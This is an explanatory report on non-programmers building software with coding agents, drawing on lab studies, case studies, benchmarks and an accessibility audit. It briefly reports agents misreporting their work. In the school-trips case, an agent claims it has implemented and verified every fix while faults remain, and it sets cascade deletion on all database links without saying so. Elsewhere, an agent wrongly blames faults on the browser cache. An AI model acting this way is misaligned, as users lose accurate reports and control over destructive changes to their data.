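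Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the people in its data chose to use it. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) notes that early adopters tend to be more motivated to experiment and more comfortable with new tools, so a comparison may reflect differences between people as much as the effect of the tool. Lawyers who try a coding agent are probably not typical of their profession, and those who gave up quickly contribute few sessions. The small gap between occupations describes people who were willing to try an agent and keep using it, and may not hold for a typical nurse or facilities manager whose employer gives them one.

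### A laboratory test with students

Thorgeirsson and colleagues avoided some of these problems by giving everyone the same tasks. They paid 100 students in Zurich 55 Swiss francs each for a session of an hour and three quarters, and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The students used an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. They could type requests and try the resulting application, but they couldn't see the code.

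Each student had three tasks. Two were to rebuild a sample application and to add features to an existing one, with applications from everyday settings such as meal planning and exam scheduling. The third used a small application with meaningless labels, so that the model couldn't guess what to build from a word like "scheduler". The students had no written specification to copy, so they had to explore the samples and describe what they saw. A grader who didn't know the students' other results then scored how each feature behaved.

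The students also took a 12-question computer-science test on definitions, working out what a piece of code does, and completing code. They each wrote an essay of 300 to 450 words explaining a technical concept to a non-expert and took a general reasoning test.

Students scored an average of only 45 out of 100 on the building tasks. Computer-science achievement accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in scores (*r* = .39) and writing skill for 8 per cent (*r* = .29). Together, they accounted for 21 per cent, which leaves most of the differences between students unexplained. A student one standard deviation above average on the computer-science test would be expected to score about seven points higher on the building tasks than an average student.

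General reasoning accounts for part of both correlations. After controlling for it, the correlation for computer science fell to .28 but remained statistically significant, while the correlation for writing fell to .19 and was no longer significant. Writing may still matter, since a sample of 100 can easily miss an effect of that size, but this study can't clearly separate the effect of writing from that of general reasoning.

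An expert graded the students' prompts for coherence, clarity and suitable detail without seeing the resulting applications. Students with better prompts built better applications (*r* = .48), and prompt quality accounted for about half of the link between writing skill and results. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite an analysis of beginners' prompts by Lucchetti and colleagues, who found that the information in a prompt predicted success better than its technical vocabulary did. Rewording a failed prompt without adding information rarely helped. For the clinic manager, adding that no early shift may follow a late one would probably help more than finding the programmer's word for such a rule.

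It is less clear why computer science helped. The students couldn't see the code, so the advantage can't have come from reading or repairing it. More practice with AI doesn't explain it either, because students who used language models more frequently tended to score lower on the building tasks (*r* = −.26). Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer-science courses may teach people to break a problem into parts and to describe behaviour precisely. Their study is correlational, though, so it doesn't show that taking such a course would improve results.

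Every student in the study had completed an introductory computer-science course and had already used language models for programming tasks. The study therefore compares people who all had some training, and the difference between having no programming knowledge and having a little could be larger than the differences it measured.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Anthropic concludes that domain expertise, not coding proficiency, makes people effective with its agent, whereas Thorgeirsson and colleagues found that computer-science achievement was the stronger of their two main predictors. The link between a computing background and success was also much weaker in Anthropic's data. If success is treated as a yes-or-no outcome, the gap between 34 and 29 per cent corresponds to a correlation of at most about .05 between having a software occupation and succeeding, compared with .39 for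 computer-science achievement in the Zurich study.

Some of that difference comes from the measures. Occupation is a crude measure of programming knowledge, and a yes-or-no outcome discards much of the information in a graded score, so both weaken a correlation. The models also differ. Anthropic's sessions began five months after the release of the model that the students used, and newer models may need less help from the user. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it, and the steady gap in Anthropic's data does not support it.

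The choice of task probably matters more. People in Anthropic's data mostly brought their own work, so the accountant could draw on years of accounting. The students had to describe applications that someone else had chosen and that they had seen for only a few minutes. They had little domain knowledge to draw on, so general skills such as breaking down a problem and writing clearly would explain more of the result. The Zurich tasks are a fair test of directing an agent, but they don't test the domain knowledge that would be the clinic manager's main advantage.

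The two studies also measure different kinds of expertise. The Zurich study tested knowledge of computer science separately from the building tasks. Anthropic's rating covers whatever knowledge the task calls for, and most of the tasks were about software. One of its example conversations is rated expert because it shows deep knowledge of the code and the technical environment. When a software engineer repairs a database, domain expertise and programming expertise are the same thing. Anthropic's finding that experts do better therefore includes many cases where the expertise was in programming, so it is weaker evidence that domain expertise helps an accountant than Anthropic's summary suggests.

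On this reading, the results are compatible. A computer-science course may help people give precise instructions and ask for sensible checks, and Anthropic's model would count both as expertise at the task. Someone who knows the work well may be just as precise without such a course. Neither study shows that knowing the work helps as much as the course does, because neither gave the same job to trained programmers and to untrained people who knew the domain.

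### Experiments with insiders and outsiders

The closest finished experiment on insiders and outsiders is about writing articles. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI lets people do the work of another occupation. They studied 78 employees at IG, a British financial technology company, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI helps employees learn faster but hits an ‘expertise wall’*. The insiders were web analysts who regularly wrote for the company's site. Marketing specialists were the near outsiders, and software developers and data scientists were the distant ones. Everyone planned an article and then wrote it, and the researchers randomly chose who got the company's AI tools.

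With AI, the marketing specialists and the technical staff (developers and data scientists) both planned articles about as well as the web analysts, but only the marketing specialists also wrote them about as well. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that the technical staff couldn't recognise the value of the AI's usable drafts and made them worse by editing them as if they were technical documentation. They cut persuasive passages, shortened articles below the best length for search engines and removed invitations to the reader to act. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff" to make a text sound more like marketing.

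These findings don't apply directly to software, because the clinic manager is both an insider and an outsider. The manager can recognise a bad rota as easily as a web analyst recognises a dull article, but is a distant outsider on database permissions. The experiment suggests that AI will help less with the permissions, because the manager can't judge what the agent proposes. But some faults in a program, unlike those in an article, show up when it runs, and an agent can find and repair those without the user's judgement. The experiment also had only about 13 people in each of its six conditions (three groups, with and without AI), too few to show that outsiders and insiders planned equally well.

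Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code (*Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, 2026). This group was more likely than the control group to use AI for cleaning data (34 against 25 per cent), analysis (42 against 35) and checking whether results held up under other assumptions (39 against 28). After six months they had started 14 per cent more empirical projects than the control group, but they had not submitted or posted more papers.

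The same study followed about 250 researchers who had taken up coding agents on their own. They produced more research than non-adopters, and an automated grader rated their work higher. The number of papers did not change in the randomised group, which suggests that part of this difference comes from who adopts early. Anthropic's session data may reflect the same selection. But six months is a short time to produce a social-science paper, so the extra projects may still lead to publications. Many quantitative social scientists already write code to analyse data, which makes these researchers an easier case than most domain experts.

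Two registered trials come closer to testing untrained builders, but neither registry entry contains results yet. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) randomised 6,806 employees of a large Indian IT services firm and expected about 5,000 to attend. The sample includes 2,556 "non-coders" from functions such as sales and marketing. Participants were to spend two 3.5-hour blocks adding features to an internal document-management application, and hidden tests would grade their code. The non-coders received either a weaker AI model or a choice of models that included stronger ones. Some of the experts and developers worked without AI.

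Participants receive a formal specification in one block and, in the other, a transcript of an interview in which a non-technical person informally describes the same requirements. Bennett and colleagues predict that AI will help less with the interviews, because participants must first work out the exact rules. They also removed tasks that the strongest model could solve on its first attempt from the formal specification, so a person who only pastes in the assignment should not get full marks. The trial should therefore show how much programming knowledge still adds when everyone has an agent. But the salespeople will work on document management rather than a sales problem of their own, so the trial won't show how far domain knowledge makes up for a lack of programming knowledge.

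In *Production with and by AI*, Conlon (2026) asks whether a person adds anything to what a coding agent would make alone. In the first round, 297 online participants each designed three web games with an agent, sending it three messages per game. Conlon planned a second round with up to 180 people in creative jobs, such as graphic designers and game developers. Other participants rate these games, along with games the AI designed without human input, for fun, creativity, polish and clarity, and state what they would pay to play them. If the creative workers' games do better than the others, it would be some evidence that domain knowledge carries over into software, though three messages per game give them little room to use it.

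### What a working grasp of the domain replaces

People are most likely to gain if they know a task well enough to describe it exactly and notice a wrong answer. They don't need to be leading experts, since intermediates in Anthropic's data did nearly as well. Untrained people also don't seem to find the process more frustrating. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), non-developers, novices and professionals reported similar experiences of vibe coding. People who know neither the task nor programming gain much less, and they give up more often when something breaks.

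Domain knowledge seems to be a better substitute for coding ability than for knowledge of how software works, because a person's expertise varies by task. The clinic manager is an expert when specifying rest periods but a novice an hour later, when the agent asks how staff should log in. If Anthropic's rates carry over to these smaller jobs, the manager would do about as well as a professional on the rest periods and much worse on the login. Jobs like the login are common in shared software but rare in personal tools.

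Even so, comparing domain experts with professional programmers understates how much AI widens access, because people who can't program can build almost nothing without it. In analyzing their trial, Bennett and colleagues set the non-coders' score without AI to zero. The evidence for a gain is strongest for small tasks that the user understands and can judge by looking at the result. No study here followed an untrained person from a first request to a finished tool that other people relied on.

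## Deciding what to build and how to structure it

A request such as "make me a rota for my nurses" leaves most of the program undecided, and the agent has to fill the gaps as it writes the code. The gaps can be in the specification, such as when staff may break a rule, or in the architecture, such as what happens when two people change the rota at once. People made most of the planning decisions in the sessions Anthropic analyzed, but a count of decisions can miss choices that nobody noticed.

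### Turning know-how into rules

The clinic manager never puts two newly qualified nurses on the same night shift, but may not think to include this rule in the request because it is tacit knowledge, which people apply without stating it. *Requirements are All You Need* (Robinson and Lawrence, 2024) sets out a research agenda for building software from requirements alone. One of its three areas is elicitation, the work of drawing requirements out of people. The other two are testing, and deployment and maintenance.

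Suppose the manager does remember, and types "at least one experienced nurse on every night shift". The program still needs a definition of "experienced", perhaps two years in the job, and it needs the exceptions. If the only experienced nurse calls in sick at nine in the evening, the manager might let the shift go ahead with a doctor on call, but would never plan it that way a month in advance.

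An acceptance test then sets out the right answer for a specific case. For example, if Amira, three months qualified, and Ben, with five years' experience, are scheduled for Saturday night and Ben calls in sick, the program should warn the manager and not quietly fill the gap with Chloe, who started in May. Writing this test takes no programming. Because the expected answer comes from the manager, the test also guards against an agent checking its work against its own misreading. Old rotas are a good source of such tests. If the program's rota for last March differs from the manager's handmade one, either the program is wrong or the manager followed a rule that is missing from the program.

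### One clinic, then two

The data model, which sets out what a program stores and how the pieces connect, is usually the hardest part of the architecture to change later. The simplest model for the rota stores each shift with a date, a time and a nurse. This works for one clinic, but if a second clinic wants to use the program, the model has no field to record which clinic each shift belongs to.

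| Data model | One clinic | Two clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Each shift has a date, a time and a nurse | Works | The program can't tell the two clinics' Saturday nights apart |
| As above, and each nurse has a clinic | Works | A nurse who works at both needs two records, so the program misses a late shift at one followed by an early shift at the other |
| Each shift has a clinic, and a separate list links nurses to clinics | Works, though the clinic is always the same | Works |

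The second model, though a tempting fix, breaks the rule about rest between shifts that the manager carefully specified. Moving to the third model means changing every page and report that assumed a single clinic. Each request for data must also name the clinic. If the agent leaves the clinic out of one request, one clinic's manager can read the other's sick notes.

Professional developers have run into the same fault. *Context Before Code* (Shuvo, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that a small, experienced team built largely by prompting. One was a learning platform on which several organisations keep separate projects. The early generated code didn't restrict its database queries to the current project, so users could have reached other projects' data. Generated code usually lacked rules about isolation and user roles unless the prompt spelled them out. The team checked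 the repaired version by creating several organisations and trying to get from one into another, both through the screens and by sending requests directly to the server. A clinic manager could do the on-screen part of that test with two invented clinics. The paper is a retrospective account of two projects, so it can't show how often agents make this mistake.

The builder also has to decide what happens when two people edit the rota at once. If the manager gives Saturday to Amira while a deputy gives it to Ben, the simplest program keeps whichever version arrives last, without alerting the manager or the deputy. It could instead lock the shift while one person edits it, or warn the second person before saving. An agent that tests the program in a single browser window won't find the problem. If the program links to other systems, the builder must also decide which record counts when they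 disagree, such as when the rota shows a nurse on leave and payroll doesn't.

### A teacher's school-trips app

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) follows a domain expert through these decisions. Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest, had no background in software development, but she was a skilled user of Microsoft Access databases and had just finished a Google course on AI. Her co-author Christian Mancas, a computer scientist, had built her earlier apps. This time she wanted to build one herself, for managing school trips.

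Her specification, in Romanian, was under a thousand words long and turned much of what she knew about schools into rules. A class has between 10 and 27 pupils, a pupil belongs to one class a year, and only pupils in that class can join its trips. The app had to list everyone who hadn't paid by the day before a trip. He added four technical points, including that links between tables must always lead to an existing record and that only one person would use the app at a time.

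Google AI Studio, a platform for building apps with Google's Gemini models, produced the app in seven minutes. The app had nine correctly linked tables and realistic sample data. When a user added pupils to a trip, it offered only eligible ones. Christian Mancas took about four hours to build an Access version by hand from the same specification.

Testing the generated app took the pair more than 24 hours. The app broke some rules stated in the specification. For example, the pop-up calendar blocked birth dates before 2013, but a user could type in any date, even one in the future. In two of the queries, the column headings had shifted one place to the left. The app also broke rules that nobody had written down. It let the pair move a trip to the year 1, although a class can take trips only during its own school year. Mancas and Mancas consider this rule trivial to infer, but a teacher would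 hardly think of writing it down.

A second paper, *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026), describes the repairs. The first list the pair sent back to the agent contained 13 general rules, more than 20 specific faults and ten requests for improvements. Ten minutes later the agent reported that it had implemented and verified everything, but users could still type impossible birth dates, Access couldn't open the new backup files, and resizing a column sometimes crashed the app. Two more rounds of corrections fixed nearly all of this. The app stopped accepting impossible birth dates after the pair added a rule that nobody lives for less than a day or more than 140 years. A full retest at the end found no new faults.

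By then the two of them had spent more than 56 hours testing and reporting faults, while the agent had worked for three hours and 19 minutes. The 56 hours aren't comparable with the four hours spent on the Access version, because they include features beyond the original specification and nobody reported how long the Access version took to test. But nearly all the human time after the specification was written went into finding out what the app did and deciding what it should have done.

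Christian Mancas found the most dangerous fault by reading the database script that the app exported. The agent had set every link to "cascade", which means that deleting one record also deletes all the records that depend on it. Removing a single county could wipe out its towns, schools, classes and trips, hundreds of rows in seven other tables. Nobody had asked for this, and for two versions the agent didn't mention it. Cristina Mancas, who did about 80 per cent of the testing, worked through the screens and would probably have discovered the fault only by deleting a county. The agent later removed the setting from the exported script, but it is unclear whether the running app still deletes records this way.

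Mancas and Mancas provide better evidence that a teacher could write most of a workable specification and find most of the visible faults than that non-developers can obtain a bug-free app. They say they have proved the latter, but one app can't prove that, especially when a computer scientist examined its database. They then shared the app with the teacher's colleagues, although the specification had described a program for one user at a time.

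### Five days of recorded prompts

Giuseppe Destefanis, a researcher at University College London, kept a more detailed record of what a person contributes. In five days in 2026, he used Claude Code to build a platform for analysing data about software projects, without writing any code himself. The platform took 552 prompts and had 118 Python files and more than 200 automated tests. Russo summarises the resulting white paper in *The New Engineering Judgment*.

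Destefanis used the first 98 prompts, or 18 per cent, to work out the requirements, architecture and a work plan before the agent wrote any code. The result was a 68-page architecture document. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent reread the document whenever early instructions dropped out during long sessions. Another 79 prompts gave direct technical guidance, such as the cause of a fault or a correction to the data model. About 8 per cent of all prompts dealt with the agent's habits. It tended to over-engineer, and at least five times it wrongly attributed a fault to the browser's stored copies of pages.

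The most persistent bug made charts from one session of work appear in another. Destefanis fixed it by stating the rule in plain words: show a chart only if its session is selected. The rota program needs the same kind of rule to keep two clinics separate. Stating the rule doesn't require a programming language, but the person has to recognise that a condition is missing. A clinic manager who sees a colleague's shifts in the wrong place might report only that the page is broken.

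Destefanis's conference profile on Researchr, *Giuseppe Destefanis*, lists software engineering and the mining of software repositories among his research interests. He was an expert both in what the tool was for and in how to build it, so his case doesn't show how an untrained builder would do. He also didn't build the platform a second time without the planning, so we can't tell what the 98 prompts saved him.

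*I Built a Social App in a Week with Claude Code* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a less planned approach. Meiklejohn sent 384 messages over six days, typically replying within half a minute, and fixed things as they broke. He agreed with the usage report that called his style "reactive and corrective rather than spec-driven". The app was still worth sharing with friends, so a working app doesn't require 68 pages of architecture, although a private app for friends can tolerate more surprises than a clinic's rota.

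A middle course, with a short specification, may suit domain experts better. Hultberg (2026), the author of *Building with Claude Code (without touching the keyboard much)*, is a product manager who isn't a developer but has worked with engineers for a couple of decades. He found Destefanis's method familiar but the long document excessive. He has the agent read what already exists and draft a short specification, then asks for separate security and architecture reviews before the agent changes anything.

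### What agents choose when nobody tells them

Agents make some choices almost identically. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) reports a test of four agents from two providers on six small conventions, such as whether to number records with integers and how to name data fields. With no existing code to imitate, the agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs. When the six existing parts of a program all did the opposite, the agents followed them, again in 359 of 360 runs.

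The second result matters more for the clinic. If agents treat data models as they treat these conventions, then once six pages of the rota program leave out the clinic, the seventh will too. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment didn't test anything that large, but it is a reason to settle the structure early.

Larger structures seem to vary more. Konrad and colleagues coined "vibe architecting" for architectural decisions that agents make and nobody reviews. They showed that prompt wording alone can produce structurally different systems for the same task, according to *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026). That paper measured the effect with eleven structural metrics under four sets of instructions and found that its size depended on the code's existing architecture. A manager who asks for "a rota for our nurses" and one who asks for "a rota system for clinics" could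 therefore get different data models without either meaning to choose one.

Professionals try to steer these choices with written guidance, but *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc. Some developers add an architecture file, others put advice in the agent's standing instructions, and others let the agent infer the structure from the code. A clinic manager couldn't write an architecture file unaided but could ask the agent to draft one, as Destefanis did, though the manager would then have difficulty judging the draft.

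### Planning modes and agents that ask questions

Several products now separate planning from coding. Claude Code has a Plan Mode, and Amazon's Kiro writes and maintains design documents alongside the code. Both let a person object before the agent builds anything, but the decisions are in long passages of prose, where the easiest response is to approve everything. Another approach is to have the agent interview the user. *How we Claude Code*, Claude briefs' summary of an Anthropic workshop, lists such interviews among the methods Anthropic's teams use to uncover requirements.

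In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system around this idea. A programmer types a goal into Aporia, and an agent replies with yes-or-no questions, five at a time, each with arguments for both answers. For a program that manages papers submitted to a conference, the agent might ask whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. Every answer goes into a list called the Decision Bank, which the programmer can edit. A second agent turns each decision into a set of tests. When the programmer is satisfied, a third agent writes the code and runs the tests against it.

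The study had 14 participants, six professional engineers and eight students, all of whom could program in Python. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 on another with ordinary Claude Code, in varying order and with the same model. One task was to control who could see which details of a paper, and the other was to suggest suitable reviewers. Afterwards, participants described the rules the program now enforced without looking at it, and the researchers compared these descriptions with the code.

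With Aporia, 4.7 per cent of the rules participants described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1 per cent with Claude Code. One participant believed that unrelated users could see nothing, but they could still open a paper's PDF. Participants also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, although the researchers had to split up the Claude Code conversations by hand to count them. Participants didn't find working with Aporia more demanding. With Claude Code, seven people began to doubt their design only when they had to describe it in the survey.

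The questions and the Decision Bank seem to have provided most of the benefit. Participants rated the bank 4.4 out of 5 and the tests 3.3, and 11 of the 14 said they didn't always engage with the tests. Some admitted to clicking "yes" without much thought. One participant asked the program to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded an author, although it had no data on mentoring or funding.

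The main result measures whether people understood what they had built, not whether they decided well, and a study of 14 programmers on short tasks is weak evidence for general claims. Still, many of Aporia's questions are about behaviour, and a domain expert could answer them. Answering "May a nurse work at more than one clinic?" takes no knowledge of databases, and the answer would rule out the first two data models in the table. The tests would help the manager less if even programmers seldom read them, though the agent can still use them to check its work.

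### Building from a complete specification

Good decisions still have to be turned into a running system, and business software often has many parts that must work together. *SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can build such systems, using 30 tasks based on existing open-source products. SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers use over the internet, such as a billing or customer-records system. Each task comes with a requirements document, on average 4,363 lines long, that covers data models, permissions and business rules, and a separate file that clarifies details the document leaves ambiguous. The agent must build and start the whole system without human help.

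The benchmark has 5,370 checks, and later ones depend on earlier ones. For instance, if nobody can log in, the checks that need a logged-in user don't run. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had the best result, 20.68 per cent. Access control was among the weak areas. Systems for commerce and finance, where orders, bills and balances have to agree, generally scored lower than security and infrastructure systems.

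Ren and colleagues also examined 480 units of functionality from two of the agents. In 63.5 per cent of them, the parts of the system never ran stably together. Another 32.1 per cent looked accessible but were structurally incomplete. Only 3.8 per cent got far enough for incomplete business logic to become the main problem. Some agents stopped too soon. In one harness, GPT-5.4 averaged 36 steps and about seven minutes. MiniMax M2.7 took 279 steps in the same harness but scored slightly lower because it kept repairing the wrong thing.

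These scores are far below those on Vibe Code Bench, which supplies ready-made services such as login. SaaSBench requires larger systems with prescribed components, and an agent loses most of the later points if its system fails at the early step of starting up. The SaaSBench results are from spring 2026 models. The best score on Vibe Code Bench has risen fast, so 20.68 per cent probably understates what current agents would achieve.

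SaaSBench provides little evidence about whether agents choose good architectures, since most of those choices are already specified in the requirements document. It shows that, at least for the spring models, a very detailed specification wasn't enough to get a complex system running. The clinic's rota is much closer to a Vibe Code Bench task, unless it has to exchange data with payroll, the staff directory and the second clinic's system.

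### Whether architecture remains human work

Agents already propose sound structures for common kinds of application. Mancas and Mancas criticise much of what Google AI Studio did, but call it almost an expert in database design. They had told it to prevent duplicate records by comparing every column of a table. For trips, it improved on this advice by comparing only the class, destination and date, correctly leaving out the price. A person can also ask for an architectural property without knowing how to provide it. Hultberg quotes one of Destefanis's requests: "I want to be able to change the UI without touching the rest". The agent worked out which structure would allow that.

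The opposing argument is that a generally sound structure can be wrong for the setting where it is used. Jahić (2026), in *The contextual gap in GenAI for software engineering*, points out that software rarely operates in isolation, and that understanding the problem includes knowing the software's surroundings. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) adds that generated code doesn't automatically respect unstated constraints or the reasons behind earlier design decisions. Even *Prompt Driven Development with Claude Code* (2026), an enthusiastic account of producing a 7,420-line framework through prompts alone, concludes that the method works best when a person supplies the architectural vision and domain knowledge.

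Much of this disagreement goes away once architecture is split into knowledge of the clinic and knowledge of software. The manager knows, or can find out, whether a second clinic might join, whether nurses work at both, and who may read a sick note. Working out what those facts imply for tables and permissions takes software knowledge, which agents have plenty of. Problems arise when the manager doesn't realise that a fact matters and the agent doesn't ask about it. For an ordinary rota, a good set of questions at the start could do much of what an architect does, though nobody has yet tested this with people who can't program.

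It would help less with constraints that neither side knows about, such as a hospital policy on where staff data may be stored or a payroll system that another department is about to replace. An engineer who has worked in the organisation may know about these, or know who to ask. A wrong answer also does more harm in shared software. Hultberg, who has built seven or eight web apps with agents, thinks people like him can build serious systems for internal use, but wouldn't feel comfortable launching a service with many users on his own.

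## Making a tool that other people can use

A clinic manager who builds a rota program only for their own use can skip most of a designer's work. Designers interview people to learn what they need, then watch them try the result, because they are building for someone else. The manager already knows what the program needs to do and can test it by drawing up next month's rota. If the leave requests are in an awkward place, the manager will notice on the first morning and ask the agent to move them.

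In *I design with Claude Code more than Figma now*, a designer at the trading firm Jane Street describes working this way. The designer built a working prototype that added AI prompting to a database query box, and spent days using it while refining the submit button, adjusting the wording, and adding keyboard shortcuts and confirmation messages. At a previous job, these changes would have taken days or weeks of discussion with engineers, or would never have happened. The clinic manager lacks a designer's training but can use and adjust a tool in the same way.

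### Nielsen's case for user-driven design

Jakob Nielsen, a usability specialist who co-founded the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, argues in *Does User-Driven Design Still Need User-Centered Design?* (2025) that a tool with "an audience of one" becomes worth having once AI makes building cheap. Companies used to build little software and specify it in advance because programmers and designers were scarce. Most experts put the cost of a design change after launch at 100 times the cost of the same change during prototyping. With AI, a dentist might build a tool for a single practice, and the best of these tools would spread to other dentists and eventually gain thousands of users.

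The argument must account for two of Nielsen's own slogans from 1993: designers are not users, and users are not designers. The first doesn't apply when the builder is the only user. The second still does, because people who face a problem every day are often bad at designing a solution. Nielsen expects AI to make up for this, since a model can apply tens of thousands of usability guidelines, more than any person could remember. He predicts that in a few years, amateur designs made with AI will be better than most past professional designs.

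That still leaves work for UX professionals. They would pick out the best user-made tools and rebuild them for wider use, build usability principles into the AI tools, and look for recurring flaws. They would also check whether a builder's assumptions hold for people in other jobs and countries. Nielsen expects about 90 per cent of user-made designs to be bad, which would fit the growing share of new apps that almost no one uses.

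The first slogan applies again as soon as the thirty nurses start using the rota program, because the manager is now designing for other people. After spending three weeks building the program, the manager isn't a typical user of it. Nielsen saw something similar at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, which employed former repair technicians to speak for technicians in the field. After years among software developers, the former technicians thought like developers and no longer represented the average technician.

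### What the builder can't see alone

Other people don't know what the builder knows about the tool. The manager chose grey for unconfirmed shifts and "LD" for a long day, so both seem obvious to the manager. An agency nurse on a first shift may read grey as cancelled. The manager can't discover this by testing the tool without other people, because the manager already knows what grey means.

The manager also builds the tool on a laptop where the whole month fits on the screen, but most of the nurses will look at it on a phone, and some on an old ward computer. The nurses will also make different mistakes from the manager, who always enters leave in the order the program expects. A nurse with a poor connection might tap "request leave" twice and send two requests, or press the back button halfway through a shift swap and not know whether it went through.

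Disabilities are the hardest difference for the manager to notice. A blind colleague would use a screen reader, which reads the page aloud and relies on labels in the code that may not appear on the screen. A button with a picture of a calendar looks fine to the manager, but if it has no label, the screen reader may announce only "button". Someone who can't use a mouse needs to reach every control from the keyboard. Someone with weak eyesight needs text that stands out from its background, which also helps a nurse reading a phone in the sun.

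Watching a few nurses use the program would reveal many of the problems caused by users' knowledge, devices and mistakes, but an accessibility problem would show up only if one of those nurses had the relevant disability.

### An audit of 90 generated websites

An agent could spare the manager much of this if it built accessible software without being told to. Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*. They had agents build 90 websites, made up of 30 course catalogues, 30 meal planners and 30 travel journals with charts. The agents were Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max at several levels of reasoning effort. Each agent received data files and a prompt of 225 to 680 words that described the features but not how to build them.

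Many faults appear only after someone opens a form or moves to another page, so the researchers audited whole journeys through each site. On the meal planner, for example, a script created a recipe, added it to the weekly plan and ticked items off the shopping list. At set points it saved the state of the page, and three automated checkers compared each saved page with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The guidelines set separate success criteria, such as a minimum contrast between text and background. The journeys also showed whether the features worked.

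The accessibility score combines two shares:

Score = 100 × [1 − (V + C)/2]

V is the share of the site's interface elements with a detected violation, and C is the share of the checkers' criteria that the site breaks at least once. A site that has violations in 14 per cent of its elements and breaks 9 per cent of the criteria scores 88.5, close to the average of 88.33. A high score doesn't mean that most disabled people can use the site. If the only fault is a missing label on the button that saves a recipe, the score will be close to 100, but a blind user may be unable to save anything.

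None of the 90 websites was fully accessible, although 80 of them had perfect functional scores. Each site had between 2 and 425 elements with accessibility violations, with an average of about 80. All 90 had text with too little contrast. Low contrast affected an average of 63 elements per site, probably because one poor colour choice affects every heading and button that uses it.

Other faults depended on what the site had to do. In 27 of the 30 meal planners, form fields lacked reliable labels. In 25 of the 30 travel journals, the charts had defects in the hidden information that screen readers need. Some course catalogues had areas that a keyboard user couldn't scroll. The rota program would have forms and a dense calendar, so it most resembles the meal planner, the project with the lowest average score (86.17).

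The choice of model affected the scores. When Huq and colleagues compared the models at high reasoning effort, Sonnet 5 averaged 92.85, DeepSeek 90.20, Qwen 89.19 and GPT-5.6 Sol 84.77. Neither the choice of agent nor the level of reasoning effort made a significant difference. Scores varied almost as much between runs of the same setup as between models. Across three runs, the best and worst scores differed by 6.6 points on average, so one good result is weak evidence that the same model's next site will be as good.

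### The tests with blind users

Three blind testers then tried six of the sites, two from each project. Huq and colleagues recruited them from a mailing list for blind and visually impaired programmers, so the testers were probably better than most people at working around a badly built page. The sites made without accessibility instructions came from the top quarter of scores in each project.

The testers still reported ten, seven and five problems on the meal planner; four, two and three on the course catalogue; and two, two and three on the travel journal. The checkers flagged 25 elements on the travel journal, which had the fewest reported problems, but only 15 on the meal planner, which had the most. This comparison is rough, with three testers and one site per project, but it suggests that the number of violations is a poor guide to how hard a site is to use, perhaps because one unlabelled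 form field causes more trouble than a dozen pale captions.

### Asking for accessibility

Huq and colleagues also tested whether instructions help. They rebuilt 24 of the sites with each of two Skills, keeping the agent, model and effort the same. Skills are files of guidance, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can consult when a task seems to need them. One popular Skill covered accessibility in general, and another covered only colour contrast and included scripts to measure it.

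| Average over 24 matched sites | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with too little contrast (%) | 12.53 | 4.60 | 3.98 |
| Functional correctness | 97.44 | 78.43 | 94.27 |
| Runs with an accessibility check | 0 | 11 | 19 |
| Text processed (millions of tokens) | 2.84 | 4.36 | 4.01 |

Both Skills raised the accessibility score by a little over four points, but none of the rebuilt sites was fully accessible. The general Skill improved 19 sites and made five worse. Some repairs created new faults. For example, agents gave buttons longer hidden labels that no longer matched the words on the screen. A longer label may help someone listening to the page, but the button may not respond when someone using voice control says the words they see.

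The blind testers noticed only a modest improvement from the general Skill. For each of the three projects, all three testers tried a site built with the Skill and one built without it. Across these nine comparisons, they reported fewer problems with the Skill in five, the same number in three and more in one. On the meal planner, the testers reported ten, seven and five problems without the Skill, and nine, five and six with it.

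The general Skill also lowered functional correctness by 19 points, and for the meal planners it fell from 93 to 62.5. Three planners that failed every test and five that passed them all would give 62.5, so a few complete breakdowns may account for much of the loss. The manager would notice a rota program that doesn't open, but could easily miss a smaller fault, such as a leave request that no longer saves. The contrast Skill lowered correctness by only about three points and produced a similar accessibility score. This suggests asking for one kind of improvement at a time and retesting the program after each, although Huq and colleagues did not test a series of such requests.

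### Why builders get the default

Agents mentioned accessibility at least once in 39 of the 81 original runs with readable reasoning, so the models have some knowledge of it. But none of the 90 runs included an accessibility check. Nearly half of the agents' actions were verification, and they tested only whether the features worked. Nielsen's prediction requires models to apply knowledge of usability without being asked, and these models did so only in part.

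The builder is unlikely to correct this. A sighted manager who checks the rota program by looking at it and clicking through it will find nothing wrong with an unlabelled button, and someone who has never heard of WCAG can't ask the agent to follow it. Builders who know to look can easily find help. Huq and colleagues found 3,658 different Skills on GitHub whose main purpose was web accessibility, but almost all of the 50 most popular ones start only when a user asks for them. The researchers had to rewrite the two they tested so that agents would use them unprompted.

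Huq and colleagues therefore recommend that coding agents have accessibility guidance and checks on by default, much like the protections that low-code platforms build into their components. This would reach people who don't know they need the help. Given the lost functions, the checks would also have to retest everything the program could do before.

### Agents' designs beside designers' work

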